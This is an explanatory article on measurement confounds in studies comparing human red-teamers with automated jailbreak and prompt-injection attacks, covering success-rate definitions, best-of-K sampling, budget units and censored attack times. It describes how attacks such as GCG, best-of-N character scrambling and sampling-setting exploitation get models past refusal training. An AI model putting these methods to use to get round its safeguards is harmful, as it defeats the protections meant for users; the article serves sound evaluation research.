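# Confounds in comparing human red-teamers with automated jailbreak algorithms

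## What a human-versus-algorithm comparison measures

In artificial intelligence, red teaming means attacking a model to find its weak points before someone else does. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, to refuse certain requests and to ignore instructions from people who aren't authorized to give them. Red-teamers look for inputs that get past this training. Human red-teamers write these attacks by hand, while an automated attack is a program that generates and improves them without a person writing each one. Skilled people are expensive and programs can run continuously, so developers have a practical reason to ask which finds more weak points, and several research groups have compared the two.

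Two 2025 studies reached opposite results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with a search algorithm on the same 29 test cases. Between them, the people succeeded in all 29, and the algorithm succeeded in 69%. Six months earlier, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attack attempts on Crucible, a public platform of AI hacking challenges, and reported a success rate of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. The similarity between the two automated figures is a coincidence. The human figures differ by a factor of about two, mainly because the two percentages count different things.

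### Attacks, targets and success rates

In a jailbreak, the model's own user tries to get it to do something its developer forbade, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous advice as research for a novel. A prompt injection inserts instructions that conflict with what the developer or the user wants. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, separates two forms of it. In a direct injection, the user types a message meant to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file that an agent (a model that uses tools and acts on a user's behalf) will read. A jailbreak usually produces text that somebody has to judge as harmful or not, while an indirect injection usually leads to an action, such as deleting a file, that a program can often check.

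Many studies attack a defended model, which is a model with some protection added. The 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked included extra instructions in the prompt, further training on known attacks, filters on inputs or outputs, and test signals that should stay secret from the attacker. The target behavior is the specific forbidden output or action that the attacker has to obtain. A scenario is one target behavior on one model with one defense, like each of the 29 test cases above. An attempt is one attack that the attacker submits and the model answers. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether the attempt succeeded.

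The attack success rate (ASR) summarizes the judge's decisions, but researchers disagree about its denominator. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, define it as the proportion of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates are shares of goals, and that a study needs a rule for turning many attempts into one verdict per goal. The two rates can differ widely. In the same Crucible logs, 1.97% of single queries succeeded, but users who took on a challenge eventually solved it 48.79% of the time.

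Automated attacks come in four broad families. Gradient-based attacks use the target's internal parameters to calculate which changes of wording make the forbidden output more likely. Search-based attacks keep a pool of candidate prompts, vary them, score the results and carry the best into the next round. Reinforcement-learning attacks train an attacker model by rewarding it when its prompts get closer to the goal. A language model can also act as the attacker without special training. Researchers tell it what to obtain, and it writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again.

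These families overlap. The search algorithm of Nasr and colleagues relies on a language model to suggest variations, and GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, is a language model trained by reinforcement learning that can query its target while it works. "The algorithm" in a comparison can therefore be many different things, and "the human" may be a hired expert or someone who has just signed up on a website.

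### Confounds

A confound is a difference between the two sides, other than human versus algorithm, that can change the result. Wallace and colleagues provide an example, though their study had a different aim. They took scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, removed the attacks that people had written, and had models write new ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had no access to the target, and much better when it could try its drafts on the target and revise them. GPT-Red did best of all. Changing only GPT-5.5's access to the target turned a rough tie with people into a clear win over them.

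That comparison also raises a doubt about the human attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 2,679 human attacks, which the competition's organizers sampled from successful attacks, taking up to nine for each pair of model and target behavior. A human success rate computed from that benchmark describes selected successful attacks rather than everything people submitted. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that their result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find kinds of attack that it does not.

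The wording of attackers' instructions can confound the comparison. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 manual red-teaming exercises and 190 automated methods. They found that instructions for people tend to open with an objective and often list things participants must not do, while instructions for programs tend to assign a role and often tell the program that no ethical limits apply to it. The researchers then tested 45 versions of the instructions in 22,500 attacks on five target models, keeping the attacking model, algorithm and judge the same. Success rates were higher with instructions that contained examples of harm and lower with instructions that defined the harm explicitly. All the attackers were programs, although the researchers adapted the instructions from templates written for people. The experiment therefore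 shows that wording can change a success rate, but not how much it would change a human team's.

### Estimates and estimands

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the underlying problem. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of patients on the standard one. Doctors who call the new treatment better are making a claim about future patients as well as those in the trial, so they treat the two observed rates as estimates of the unseen three-year survival rates in the wider population. Statisticians call each of these population rates an estimand, meaning the exact quantity that a measured rate should estimate.

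If researchers compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one, the new treatment could look better even if it did nothing, because its patients would have had a year less in which to die. A larger trial would only measure the wrong difference more precisely. This mistake would be hard to miss in medicine, but the Microsoft group argues that such comparisons are common in red teaming, because the label "ASR" can appear above differently defined quantities in two studies, or in two columns of the same study.

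The 100% figure estimates how often at least one member of a crowd breaks a scenario, while the 69% figure estimates how often a single run of one algorithm does. Mulla and colleagues count each user separately on each challenge, so their human figure describes individuals rather than a crowd. They place users who mixed manual and automated work in the automated group.

### The four parts of a success rate

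To state an estimand exactly, Chouldechova and colleagues ask for four things.

The first is the success criterion, an ideal rule that takes a request and the model's response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The actual judge only approximates this rule. A precise rule can still be useless, such as one that defines unsafe behavior as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of what counts as harmful and 23 gave none.

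The comparison also depends on the goal distribution, which is the population of forbidden requests that the tested ones represent. An attack success rate measured on 100 malware requests may be a poor guide to the rate on election fraud requests.

The conditions are the constraints, resources and information the attacker works with, including time, number of queries, access to the target's internals, knowledge of the defense, and instructions. Most confounds in human-versus-algorithm comparisons come from differences in these conditions.

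Last is the aggregation rule, which adds attempts up into a verdict for each goal. Let g be a request drawn from the goal distribution, let R₁, R₂ and so on be the target's responses to successive attempts, and let s be the success rule. Then two common estimands are:

- one-shot rate = Pr[ s(R₁, g) = 1 ]
- best-of-K rate = Pr[ s(Rₖ, g) = 1 for at least one k from 1 to K ]

The best-of-K rate can never be lower than the single-attempt rate if the attempts are otherwise alike, since the first attempt is among the K. (The Microsoft group calls the best-of-K rate "Top 1 of K" and notes that other researchers use "Top-1" for something else.) A pooled rate is broader still, because it counts a scenario as broken if any member of a group breaks it on any attempt.

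The group sets two requirements for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands be comparable and that a difference between them bear on the claim the researchers want to make. The trial with unequal follow-up fails this requirement before anyone collects data. Measurement validity requires that the measured numbers reflect the estimands, so the tested requests must represent the goal distribution and the judge must apply the success criteria accurately. A judge that errs more often on one side's attacks than on the other's will produce an apparent gap between two attackers whose true success rates are equal.

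Giving both sides the same procedure does not guarantee that either requirement is met, because a judge applied identically to everyone can still err unevenly. Nor is an identical procedure always necessary, though both sides must share a definition of the quantity being measured. The group's example is a toxic speech test for a system deployed in Canada, which needs one definition of toxicity but different procedures for English and French. People and programs can never follow exactly the same procedure either, since a person needs a screen and a briefing, while a program needs code and usually a numerical score to optimize.

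### Three questions

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming from these requirements when it looks only for an "existence proof", an example of bad behavior, and does not try to measure how common that behavior is. A human-versus-algorithm study may have this purpose or one of two others, and the requirements differ for each.

Nasr and colleagues say they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. For this purpose, attackers don't need equal budgets or equal numbers, and adding more of them only makes the test stronger. The researchers must keep the defended model, the target behavior, and the limits on attackers' access the same. They also need a judge that rarely raises false alarms, because a single successful attack shows that the defense can be broken. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a testing procedure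 has a false-positive probability of ε, one reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that the model can produce such output by 1/ε, or 20 when ε is 5%.

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would break a high-risk model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If that campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptably safe rise ninefold. If a campaign would break both kinds of model 90% of the time, its failure is no evidence of safety. These rates are invented, but the 29 scenarios show that failed attacks can be falsely reassuring in practice. The search algorithm broke 69% of the scenarios, and people broke all nine that it missed.

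**Which attacker does better on the same budget?** Answering this requires the same scenarios, access, knowledge of the defense, judge, and aggregation rule for both attackers, and instructions as similar as possible. It also requires a budget in a common unit, and there is no obvious one. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defense against prompt injection, seven expert red-teamers spent 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model. That is about $7 per submission and $52 per working strategy. An algorithm's budget is measured in queries and computing time. Nasr and colleagues observe that automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, who write more slowly but not necessarily less well. Equalizing attempts favors the attacker that spends longer on each one, while equalizing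 hours favors the faster attacker. The winner may depend on the unit, so a study that reports a winner without naming the unit has not answered the question.

If the comparison is meant to show which attacker better predicts real misuse, the human and the algorithm don't need to match each other. Each has to resemble the people who would attack the deployed system in their goals, skill, budget and what they can see. Chouldechova and colleagues, discussing comparisons between categories of harm, say attack success rates are clearly comparable in one case, when the requests come from actual use of a deployed system. According to Kaur, any inference from test to deployment requires enough trials, test inputs that represent deployment, and results that hold beyond the particular prompts in the test. Competition prompts represent deployment only by luck. For example, the competition that Nasr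 and colleagues ran paid a bonus for the shortest successful prompt, but a real attacker has no reason to care about prompt length.

A design that serves one of these purposes can be unsuitable for another. Giving both sides equal access makes the comparison fair, but if both can inspect the model's internal parameters, the result is weak evidence about misuse of a commercial product whose maker keeps those parameters secret.

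## Best attempt or average attempt

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work if repeated. The temperature setting controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, and higher values raise the chance of less likely ones. A success rate therefore depends on how many tries each target behavior gets, and a study can give human red-teamers and algorithms very different numbers of tries without reporting it.

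### From one attempt to many

Let p be the probability that a single attempt obtains a given target behavior. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If every attempt has the same p and the outcomes are independent, K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so:

- Pr[at least one success in K attempts] = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A request with p = 0.01 would look safe in almost any one-shot test, but the formula gives it an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts and, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a probability of 0.98 after 392.

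The formula describes one target behavior. A study covers many, some much harder to obtain than others, and its best-of-K rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over them. The average p alone does not determine this rate. The table shows three hypothetical sets of target behaviors, each with an average one-shot rate of 10%.

| Set of target behaviors | One-shot rate | Best-of-10 rate | Best-of-50 rate |
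|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| Half have p = 0.2, the rest p = 0 | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| A tenth have p = 1, the rest p = 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With enough attempts, almost every harmful request succeeds if all have the same nonzero success rate p per attempt, but no extra requests succeed if some always work and the rest never do. For a given average p, an even spread always gives the highest best-of-K rate, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^K is steepest near p = 0 and flattens as p grows. Putting a study's average p into the formula therefore gives an upper bound on its best-of-K rate.

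The gap can be large in real data. In the public prompt injection competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Participants made an average of roughly 324 attempts on each of the 37 target behaviors. If p were 0.005 for every behavior, the formula would predict at least one success on about 80% of them. Participants broke 13, or 35%, so inferring either rate from the other would have given a badly wrong answer. Uneven p may not explain the whole shortfall, because participants didn't divide their effort evenly and their attempts weren't independent.

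### Generation exploitation against GCG

Chouldechova and colleagues analyze a published comparison with this flaw. Both attacks were automated, but the same problem can arise when one attacker is a person.

In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced generation exploitation, an attack that varies the settings controlling how a model picks its words, without changing the forbidden request. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. GCG is a gradient-based attack that adds a string of characters to the request and improves the string step by step. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for generation exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

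For each request, generation exploitation drew eight responses from each of 49 combinations of settings, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to rule on. GCG ran for 500 steps, and the researchers took a single response to the final string. Generation exploitation's 0.89 is therefore in effect a best-of-392 rate, while GCG's 0.31 is a one-shot rate. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a better-matched test would have submitted 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced and counted a request as broken if any of them worked.

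They then reran generation exploitation on the same 100 requests, drawing 49 responses for each combination of settings and adding two temperatures higher than any in the original study. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the settings allowed more randomness.

The spread of p explains how the best-of-49 rate could rise while the average rate barely changed. With no randomness, a request either always works or always fails, so 49 repeats add nothing to the first response, as in the last row of the table. At higher temperatures, many requests that used to work become less reliable, while others that never worked gain a small chance of working. The average hardly changes, but at least one of 49 draws now succeeds for many more requests. Huang and colleagues claimed that some settings make a model more vulnerable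 on a single try, and the replication mostly contradicts them for the 13B model. The 7B chat model fits their claim better, since its one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

None of this shows that GCG is the stronger attack. Nobody ran it with 392 tries, so the published numbers leave the ranking open.

### Repeating the plain request

If repetition alone raises the success rate, an attack has to outperform repeated plain requests before its success can be credited to the method. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and allowed each method about 50 tries per request, but they sent the plain request only once as a baseline.

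Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests from that evaluation and also tried each one 50 times in its plain wording, on Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single plain request on this model and 88% for the best of the 17 jailbreaks, with most of the others below 60%. Repeating the plain request 50 times therefore did about as well as the best jailbreak and better than most. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing the 83% and 88% directly because they could not use the same judge as Chu and colleagues, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses.

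That caveat matters more at high K, when a judge has many chances to mistake a useless response for a harmful one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at their software's default temperature of 0.8. Their three automated judges counted no successes after one try per request, but put the success rate at 100%, 80% and 50% after 100 tries. One author read the responses and estimated about 42%, using an informal standard. Some of the 83% in the earlier experiment may therefore be false alarms, especially as the temperature there was much higher. Still, even the 42% estimate is far above the zero successes counted after one try, and only the number of tries had changed.

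### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, turned repetition into an attack of its own. Their program takes a forbidden request, scrambles some of its letters, changes capitals at random and swaps a few characters, while keeping the text readable. It sends the result, has a judge check the response, and starts again from the original request with a fresh set of random changes. It learns nothing from its failures. (N here means the same as K.)

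They ran it on 159 requests with up to 10,000 attempts each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, complied with one of the 159 plain requests (0.6%) when asked once. Its best-of-100 rate was 41% and its best-of-10,000 rate was 78%. GPT-4o reached 89% at 10,000 attempts. The researchers read every response that the automated judge had flagged and removed the false positives, so these figures are more reliable than most best-of-K rates.

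They also ran the baseline that Chu and colleagues had left out. Over 500 attempts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, random spelling changes did between 3.5 and 22 times as well as repeating the identical request. Repetition was a much weaker baseline on these models than on Llama 2, so how much of an attack's success comes from K alone varies with the target.

Extra attempts also help some attacks more than others, which can reverse a ranking. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the random text changes with ADV-LLM, another automated attack, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM had the higher one-shot rate, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt, so the two attacks would rank differently in a study that stopped at five attempts than in one that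 stopped at fifty.

### Predicting success at higher K

Since researchers can rarely afford thousands of attempts per request, they have looked for a law that would let them extrapolate. Hughes and colleagues found that −log(ASR) falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts:

- −log(ASR) ≈ a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to each model. When fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, the formula predicted the text success rate at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though it tended to underestimate the rate for the models that were jailbroken most often.

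For any single request, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slower decline to averaging across requests. Easy requests break within a few tries, after which the average failure rate depends on the hard ones. If enough requests have a very small p, that average declines as a power law.

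Feng and colleagues predict best-of-N rates by assuming that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then approximately a constant times N^(−α). A small α means that many requests have p close to zero. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values they use in a simulation, the one-shot rate is 9%, the best-of-100 rate about 74% and the best-of-1,000 rate about 89%. If every request had p = 0.09, the best-of-100 rate would be above 99.9%. Using 100 real attempts per request, they predicted the best-of-1,000 rate with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

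The exact shape of the curve is disputed. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a power law for attacks that push the model weakly and exponential growth for attacks that push it strongly, and reports good qualitative agreement on four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no clean power law. In his model, which he fitted to five modest-sized open models, the exponent drifts as N grows, and the exponential stretch is consistent with a side effect of testing a limited number of requests, since the average behaves like a single request once only the hardest few remain. Most of his experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker could not do, but he found the same structure with scrambled text.

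When comparing programs with people, the disagreement matters less than the amount of data these methods need. A program can easily make 100 attempts at each request, but a person rarely will. A researcher with 20 human attempts and 1,000 automated ones per target behavior can therefore estimate what the program would have achieved with 20, but has little basis for guessing what the person would have achieved with 1,000.

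### What people submit

A human attacker drafts a prompt, reads the reply, changes the wording and submits when something works. The submitted prompt is therefore the best of K attempts, and K is unknown if the researchers save only submissions.

In an early competition, the prompts people chose to submit succeeded almost eleven times as often as their practice attempts at the same tasks. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people tried to make three language models print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. Competitors could practice in an open playground before submitting. Of the 560,161 prompts they tried there, 7.7% worked, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 they submitted.

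Choosing the best draft probably accounts for most but not all of that difference. Each entry contained one prompt for each of ten challenges, so a competitor who improved one prompt would have had reason to resend the others, and prompts that already worked may have been counted many times. Some competitors also skipped the playground or tested their drafts with their own software.

The 2026 competition kept a similar record. Participants made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing the agent's response, submitted 67,634 of them for a verdict. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of attempts. The organizers report the rate per attempt, which is the right one to compare with an algorithm's rate per query. Using the rate per submission would make people look four times as successful only because it leaves out the attempts they chose not to submit.

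Even a complete log can undercount human attempts. Participants in that competition could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, so the second model's log might show one or two attempts and none of the earlier work on the first. People also reuse what they learned before the study and try out phrasings in their heads.

### When attempts aren't independent

People learn from failed attempts, and so do search algorithms, so the simple formula fits neither of them exactly. A more general version holds for any attacker:

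- Pr[at least one success in K attempts] = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K)

Here p₁ is the chance of success on the first attempt, p₂ the chance on the second given that the first failed, and so on. These chances rise for someone who is working out how the target reacts and fall for someone who is running out of ideas. Best-of-N jailbreaking doesn't use the results of earlier attempts, so its chances stay level for any one request, and its curve is a useful baseline for measuring how much another attacker gains by learning.

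It also matters whether the attacker resends a prompt or writes a new one. Suppose that one wording in ten always works on a certain target and the others never do. Someone who picks a wording and sends it ten times has a 10% chance of success, while someone who sends ten different wordings once each has a 65% chance. Both have made ten attempts. Biroli gives the general formula, with N wordings and M responses to each:

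- success rate = average over requests of 1 − [average over wordings of (1 − p)^M]^N

Human red-teamers tend to reword the prompt on every attempt, while generation exploitation never does, so the same number of attempts (K) can involve quite different amounts of exploration.

A single success may also be luck. When Hughes and colleagues retried text prompts that had worked once, the prompts worked again only about 30% of the time. When the organizers of the 2026 competition reran winning human attacks on the same models, many failed, although those written for Claude and GPT models worked again at least half of the time. For HackAPrompt, Schulhoff and colleagues removed most of this luck by rerunning every submitted prompt before scoring it, with the randomness set as low as the model allowed.

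Some researchers instead count a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does, so the success rate falls as k grows. A prompt with p = 0.3 has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and about a 0.0006% chance of succeeding all ten times. The first number matters to an attacker who needs one harmful answer, and the second to someone who wants a prompt that others can rely on. A study that reran its human attacks but not its automated ones would mix the two measures.

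### Matching the number of attempts

Researchers can remove most of this confound by logging every attempt on both sides, including discarded drafts, and reporting the share of scenarios broken by the first attempt, the second, the third and so on. Nguyen and colleagues recommend curves of this kind, along with a baseline in which the unmodified request gets as many tries as the attack.

If a program's attempts don't depend on one another, one large batch is enough to calculate the whole best-of-N curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) calculates it exactly. If k of M stored attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N contains at least one success is 1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N), where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With 5 successes in 50 attempts, the best-of-10 rate is 69%. The attempts have to differ, however. A model with no randomness gives the same answer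 to the same prompt every time, so 50 copies of that answer count as one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends checking how many distinct responses the batch contains.

This calculation doesn't work for people, since shuffling the attempts could put someone's tenth idea before the first. Their curve has to follow the order in which they made the attempts. It also has gaps, because people give up. A person who stops after six attempts has no result at the fiftieth. Counting that as a failure makes people look worse, while leaving it out makes them look better, since they tend to abandon the hardest targets.

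The number of attempts can be ambiguous for programs too. In one of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested, a model rewrites the request in five parallel searches of up to five rounds. The target gives up to 25 responses, but the judge sees only the five final ones. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests against Vicuna, a small open model, while a fictional-scenario attack that got one response succeeded on 32%. When the researchers gave both attacks five responses, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The size of this change is uncertain because they also cut the number of parallel searches and ran the experiment only once. The two attacks still didn't take equal effort, since rewriting needs extra calls to a model to write and check each draft.

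## Hours, queries and compute

Two attackers can make the same number of attempts but use very different amounts of resources. An attempt may be a sentence that someone typed in a minute, or the product of hundreds of calls to other models. Researchers state budgets in six main units, and each omits some of the resources used.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human minutes | Time a person spends attacking | Skill and earlier practice |
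| Queries | Messages that the target processes | Work between messages |
| Tokens | Word fragments that the models read and write | Human thought |
| GPU time | Use of the chips that run the models | Human work, and computing on a provider's chips |
| Money | Everything the study paid for | Unpaid time and earlier investment |
| Elapsed time | Time on the clock from start to success | How many people or chips worked at once |

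How GCG, the gradient-based attack from the previous section, compares with a human red-teamer depends heavily on the unit. As Nasr and colleagues point out, GCG tests 512 candidates at each of its 500 steps, so a single run evaluates the target 256,000 times to produce one string of 20 tokens. That is about 8,500 times as many queries as a person makes by sending one message a minute for half an hour. GCG may still take no longer than the person, because a GPU can evaluate many candidates at once, and GCG needs only the probability that the reply would begin as the attacker wants, not a full reply. In a 2026 experiment on one high-end GPU, AttnGCG, a variant of GCG, took about 21 minutes per request to complete 500 steps.

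*Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, by Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, is one of the few papers that report several units of effort for the same attacks. The experiment tested three automated attacks on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 18 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. One attack, GPTFuzzer, starts from jailbreak templates written by people and has a language model vary them. Another, PAPILLON, starts with no templates and writes prompts for each request separately.

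| Attack | Requests broken | Time | Queries to target | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | 3 h 9 min | 9,000 | 988,160 | $0.47 |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 | 5 h 47 min | 6,600 | 3,788,181 | $2.70 |
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | 6 h 26 min | – | – | – |

PAPILLON sent 27% fewer queries than GPTFuzzer but used 3.8 times as many tokens and cost 5.7 times as much, so counting only queries would make it look more efficient. The token and dollar figures cover only the helper models that wrote and checked prompts, because the target ran on the researchers' own machine. GPTFuzzer also succeeded on more requests, so it was more efficient per successful request in every unit, although the researchers call the margins indicative because they tested only 18 requests.

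The three attacks had an "equal budget" of 500 iterations per request, but an iteration was an optimization step for AttnGCG, a new template tried on all 18 requests for GPTFuzzer, and a single query about one request for PAPILLON.

### Why there is no neutral exchange rate

Researchers disagree about what to equalize even when they compare only automated attacks. *Fair ASR* (2026) proposes a shared limit on calls to the target because many benchmarks leave each attack at its original search settings. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reimplements published attacks, keeps those settings on purpose because a forced limit could make a method run under conditions it wasn't designed for. Instead, it plots success against the average number of tokens per query, and shows that some of the most successful attacks use many more tokens than others that do nearly as well.

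A limit on target calls doesn't count the work done between them. An attacker model could reason at length before each message, and a person could think for an hour, without using up any of the limit. *Fair ASR* mentions another approach, which adds up the floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used by the attacker, target and judge. That works for comparing programs, but a person's time can't be converted into floating-point operations.

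Wages and computing both have prices, so human and automated attacks can be compared in dollars. The comparison goes out of date, though, because the price of running a model of a given ability tends to fall quickly while an expert's hourly rate does not. Dollars also leave out limits that money can't remove. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot may run out of accounts before running out of money, because providers try to detect and ban malicious users. Someone attacking an open model on their own hardware can send as many messages as the chips can process. Needing ten thousand queries could be a serious obstacle for the first attacker and trivial for the second, so the right unit depends on whose attack the study is meant to represent.

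Any score that combines success and effort has to set how much effort counts against success. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) objects that the usual rate gives the same credit to a success on the first query as to one that uses the whole budget. Its alternative takes up to 20% off a successful attack's score, depending on how many queries the attack needed. An attack that breaks every request on its last permitted query scores 0.8, the same as one that breaks 80% of requests on the first query and fails on the rest. The 20% figure is a judgment about how much queries matter, and with a different figure the two attacks would not tie.

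*TRACE* (2026) avoids conversion by staying within each attacker's own unit. It divides the average budget spent per target behavior by the success rate to get an expected cost per success:

- cost per success = average budget ÷ ASR

It then divides the effort needed to jailbreak the defended model by the effort needed to jailbreak the undefended one, so the unit cancels. A researcher could report that a defense triples the hours people need and increases the queries a program needs tenfold. This would show which attacker the defense hinders more, but not which attacker needs less effort.

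### Success curves that cross

Even within one unit, the winner can depend on where the study stops. In the previous section, one automated attack led after a single attempt and another had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The same can happen between a person and a program. In the invented example below, both attack the same scenarios, and the table gives the share each has broken after a given number of queries per scenario. The person earns $60 an hour and takes two minutes per query, so each query costs $2. Each of the program's queries costs 5 cents, including the attacker model, the target and the judge.

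| Queries per scenario | Person: broken | Program: broken | Person: cost | Program: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 5% | $20 | $0.50 |
| 40 | 50% | 20% | $80 | $2 |
| 400 | 60% | 70% | $800 | $20 |

A study that stops at 40 queries finds that the person has a higher success rate than the program, 50% to 20%, but by 400 queries the program leads 70% to 60%. If each is given $20 per scenario, which buys 10 human queries or 400 automated ones, the program's lead widens to 70% to 30%.

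Now suppose the success data stay the same, but an engineer, also paid $60 an hour, first spends ten hours adapting the program to the defense. If the study covers ten scenarios, this adds $60 to the cost of each. A budget of $20 per scenario no longer pays for any automated queries, so the person does better at that budget, but the program does better again at $80. If the study covers 100 scenarios, the preparation adds only $6 to each, and the program already does better at $26.

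The cost per success also depends on the query cutoff. If the person always uses the full allowance, each broken scenario costs $67 with a cutoff of 10 queries, $160 with 40 and $1,333 with 400, because easy scenarios break early and later queries go to hard ones. A study with a small query budget will therefore make human red-teamers look less expensive.

Real curves have different shapes for different attacks. Against one defense, the reinforcement-learning attacker of Nasr and colleagues did badly at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and improved rapidly, so a short study would have underrated it. Their search attack had a limit of 800 queries but mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200. A higher limit would have helped it little, and the researchers suspect that running several searches in parallel would help more.

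### Times that stop at the cutoff

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues gave experienced red-teamers 30 minutes for each attempt at 240 HarmBench requests on four defended models. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defense.

These averages leave out failures. A red-teamer who would have succeeded after 45 minutes counts as a failure in the success rate and doesn't appear in the average time, so the average can't exceed the 30-minute limit however strong the defense is. If the chance of success is the same in every minute, the average must be under 15 minutes. On a very hard target the few successes are spread almost evenly over the half hour and average just under 15 minutes, while on an easier target they come sooner. Two of the four defenses had averages above 15 minutes, which suggests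 that the red-teamers' chances improved as they learned how a model reacted. Li and colleagues observe that the average time did not track the success rate.

On CYGNET, a defended model, people broke 70.4% of the requests in an average of 16.5 minutes, but this average leaves out the time spent on failures. If each request got one session, the 29.6% that failed would have used the full 30 minutes. The average would then be 20.5 minutes per request and 29 minutes per success, nearly twice the reported average. This is a simplification, because the actual procedure allowed up to three people to try each request.

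The omission was larger in a second experiment, on 43 biosecurity questions. The researchers lifted the limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. Successful submissions took 20.5 minutes on average, so even one success on every question would have taken only about 15 hours. Most of the remaining time presumably went into attacks that failed.

Query counts for automated attacks have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries their search attack needed, counting only the scenarios it broke within 800 queries. For GPT-5 Mini with a defense that marks untrusted text, that median is 73.5. But the attack broke only 47% of those scenarios, so the median over all of them is more than 800. With a different defense, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini fell from 75% to 69%. The median also fell, from 58 queries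 to 38, which alone would suggest that the defense made the model easier to break.

Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for medical trials in which some patients are still alive at the end, handles this properly. It treats an unfinished attack as censored, meaning that the time to success is unknown but longer than the time observed. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of targets still unbroken at time t is:

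- S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all success times up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of successes at one of those times, and nᵢ is the number of attacks still running just before it.

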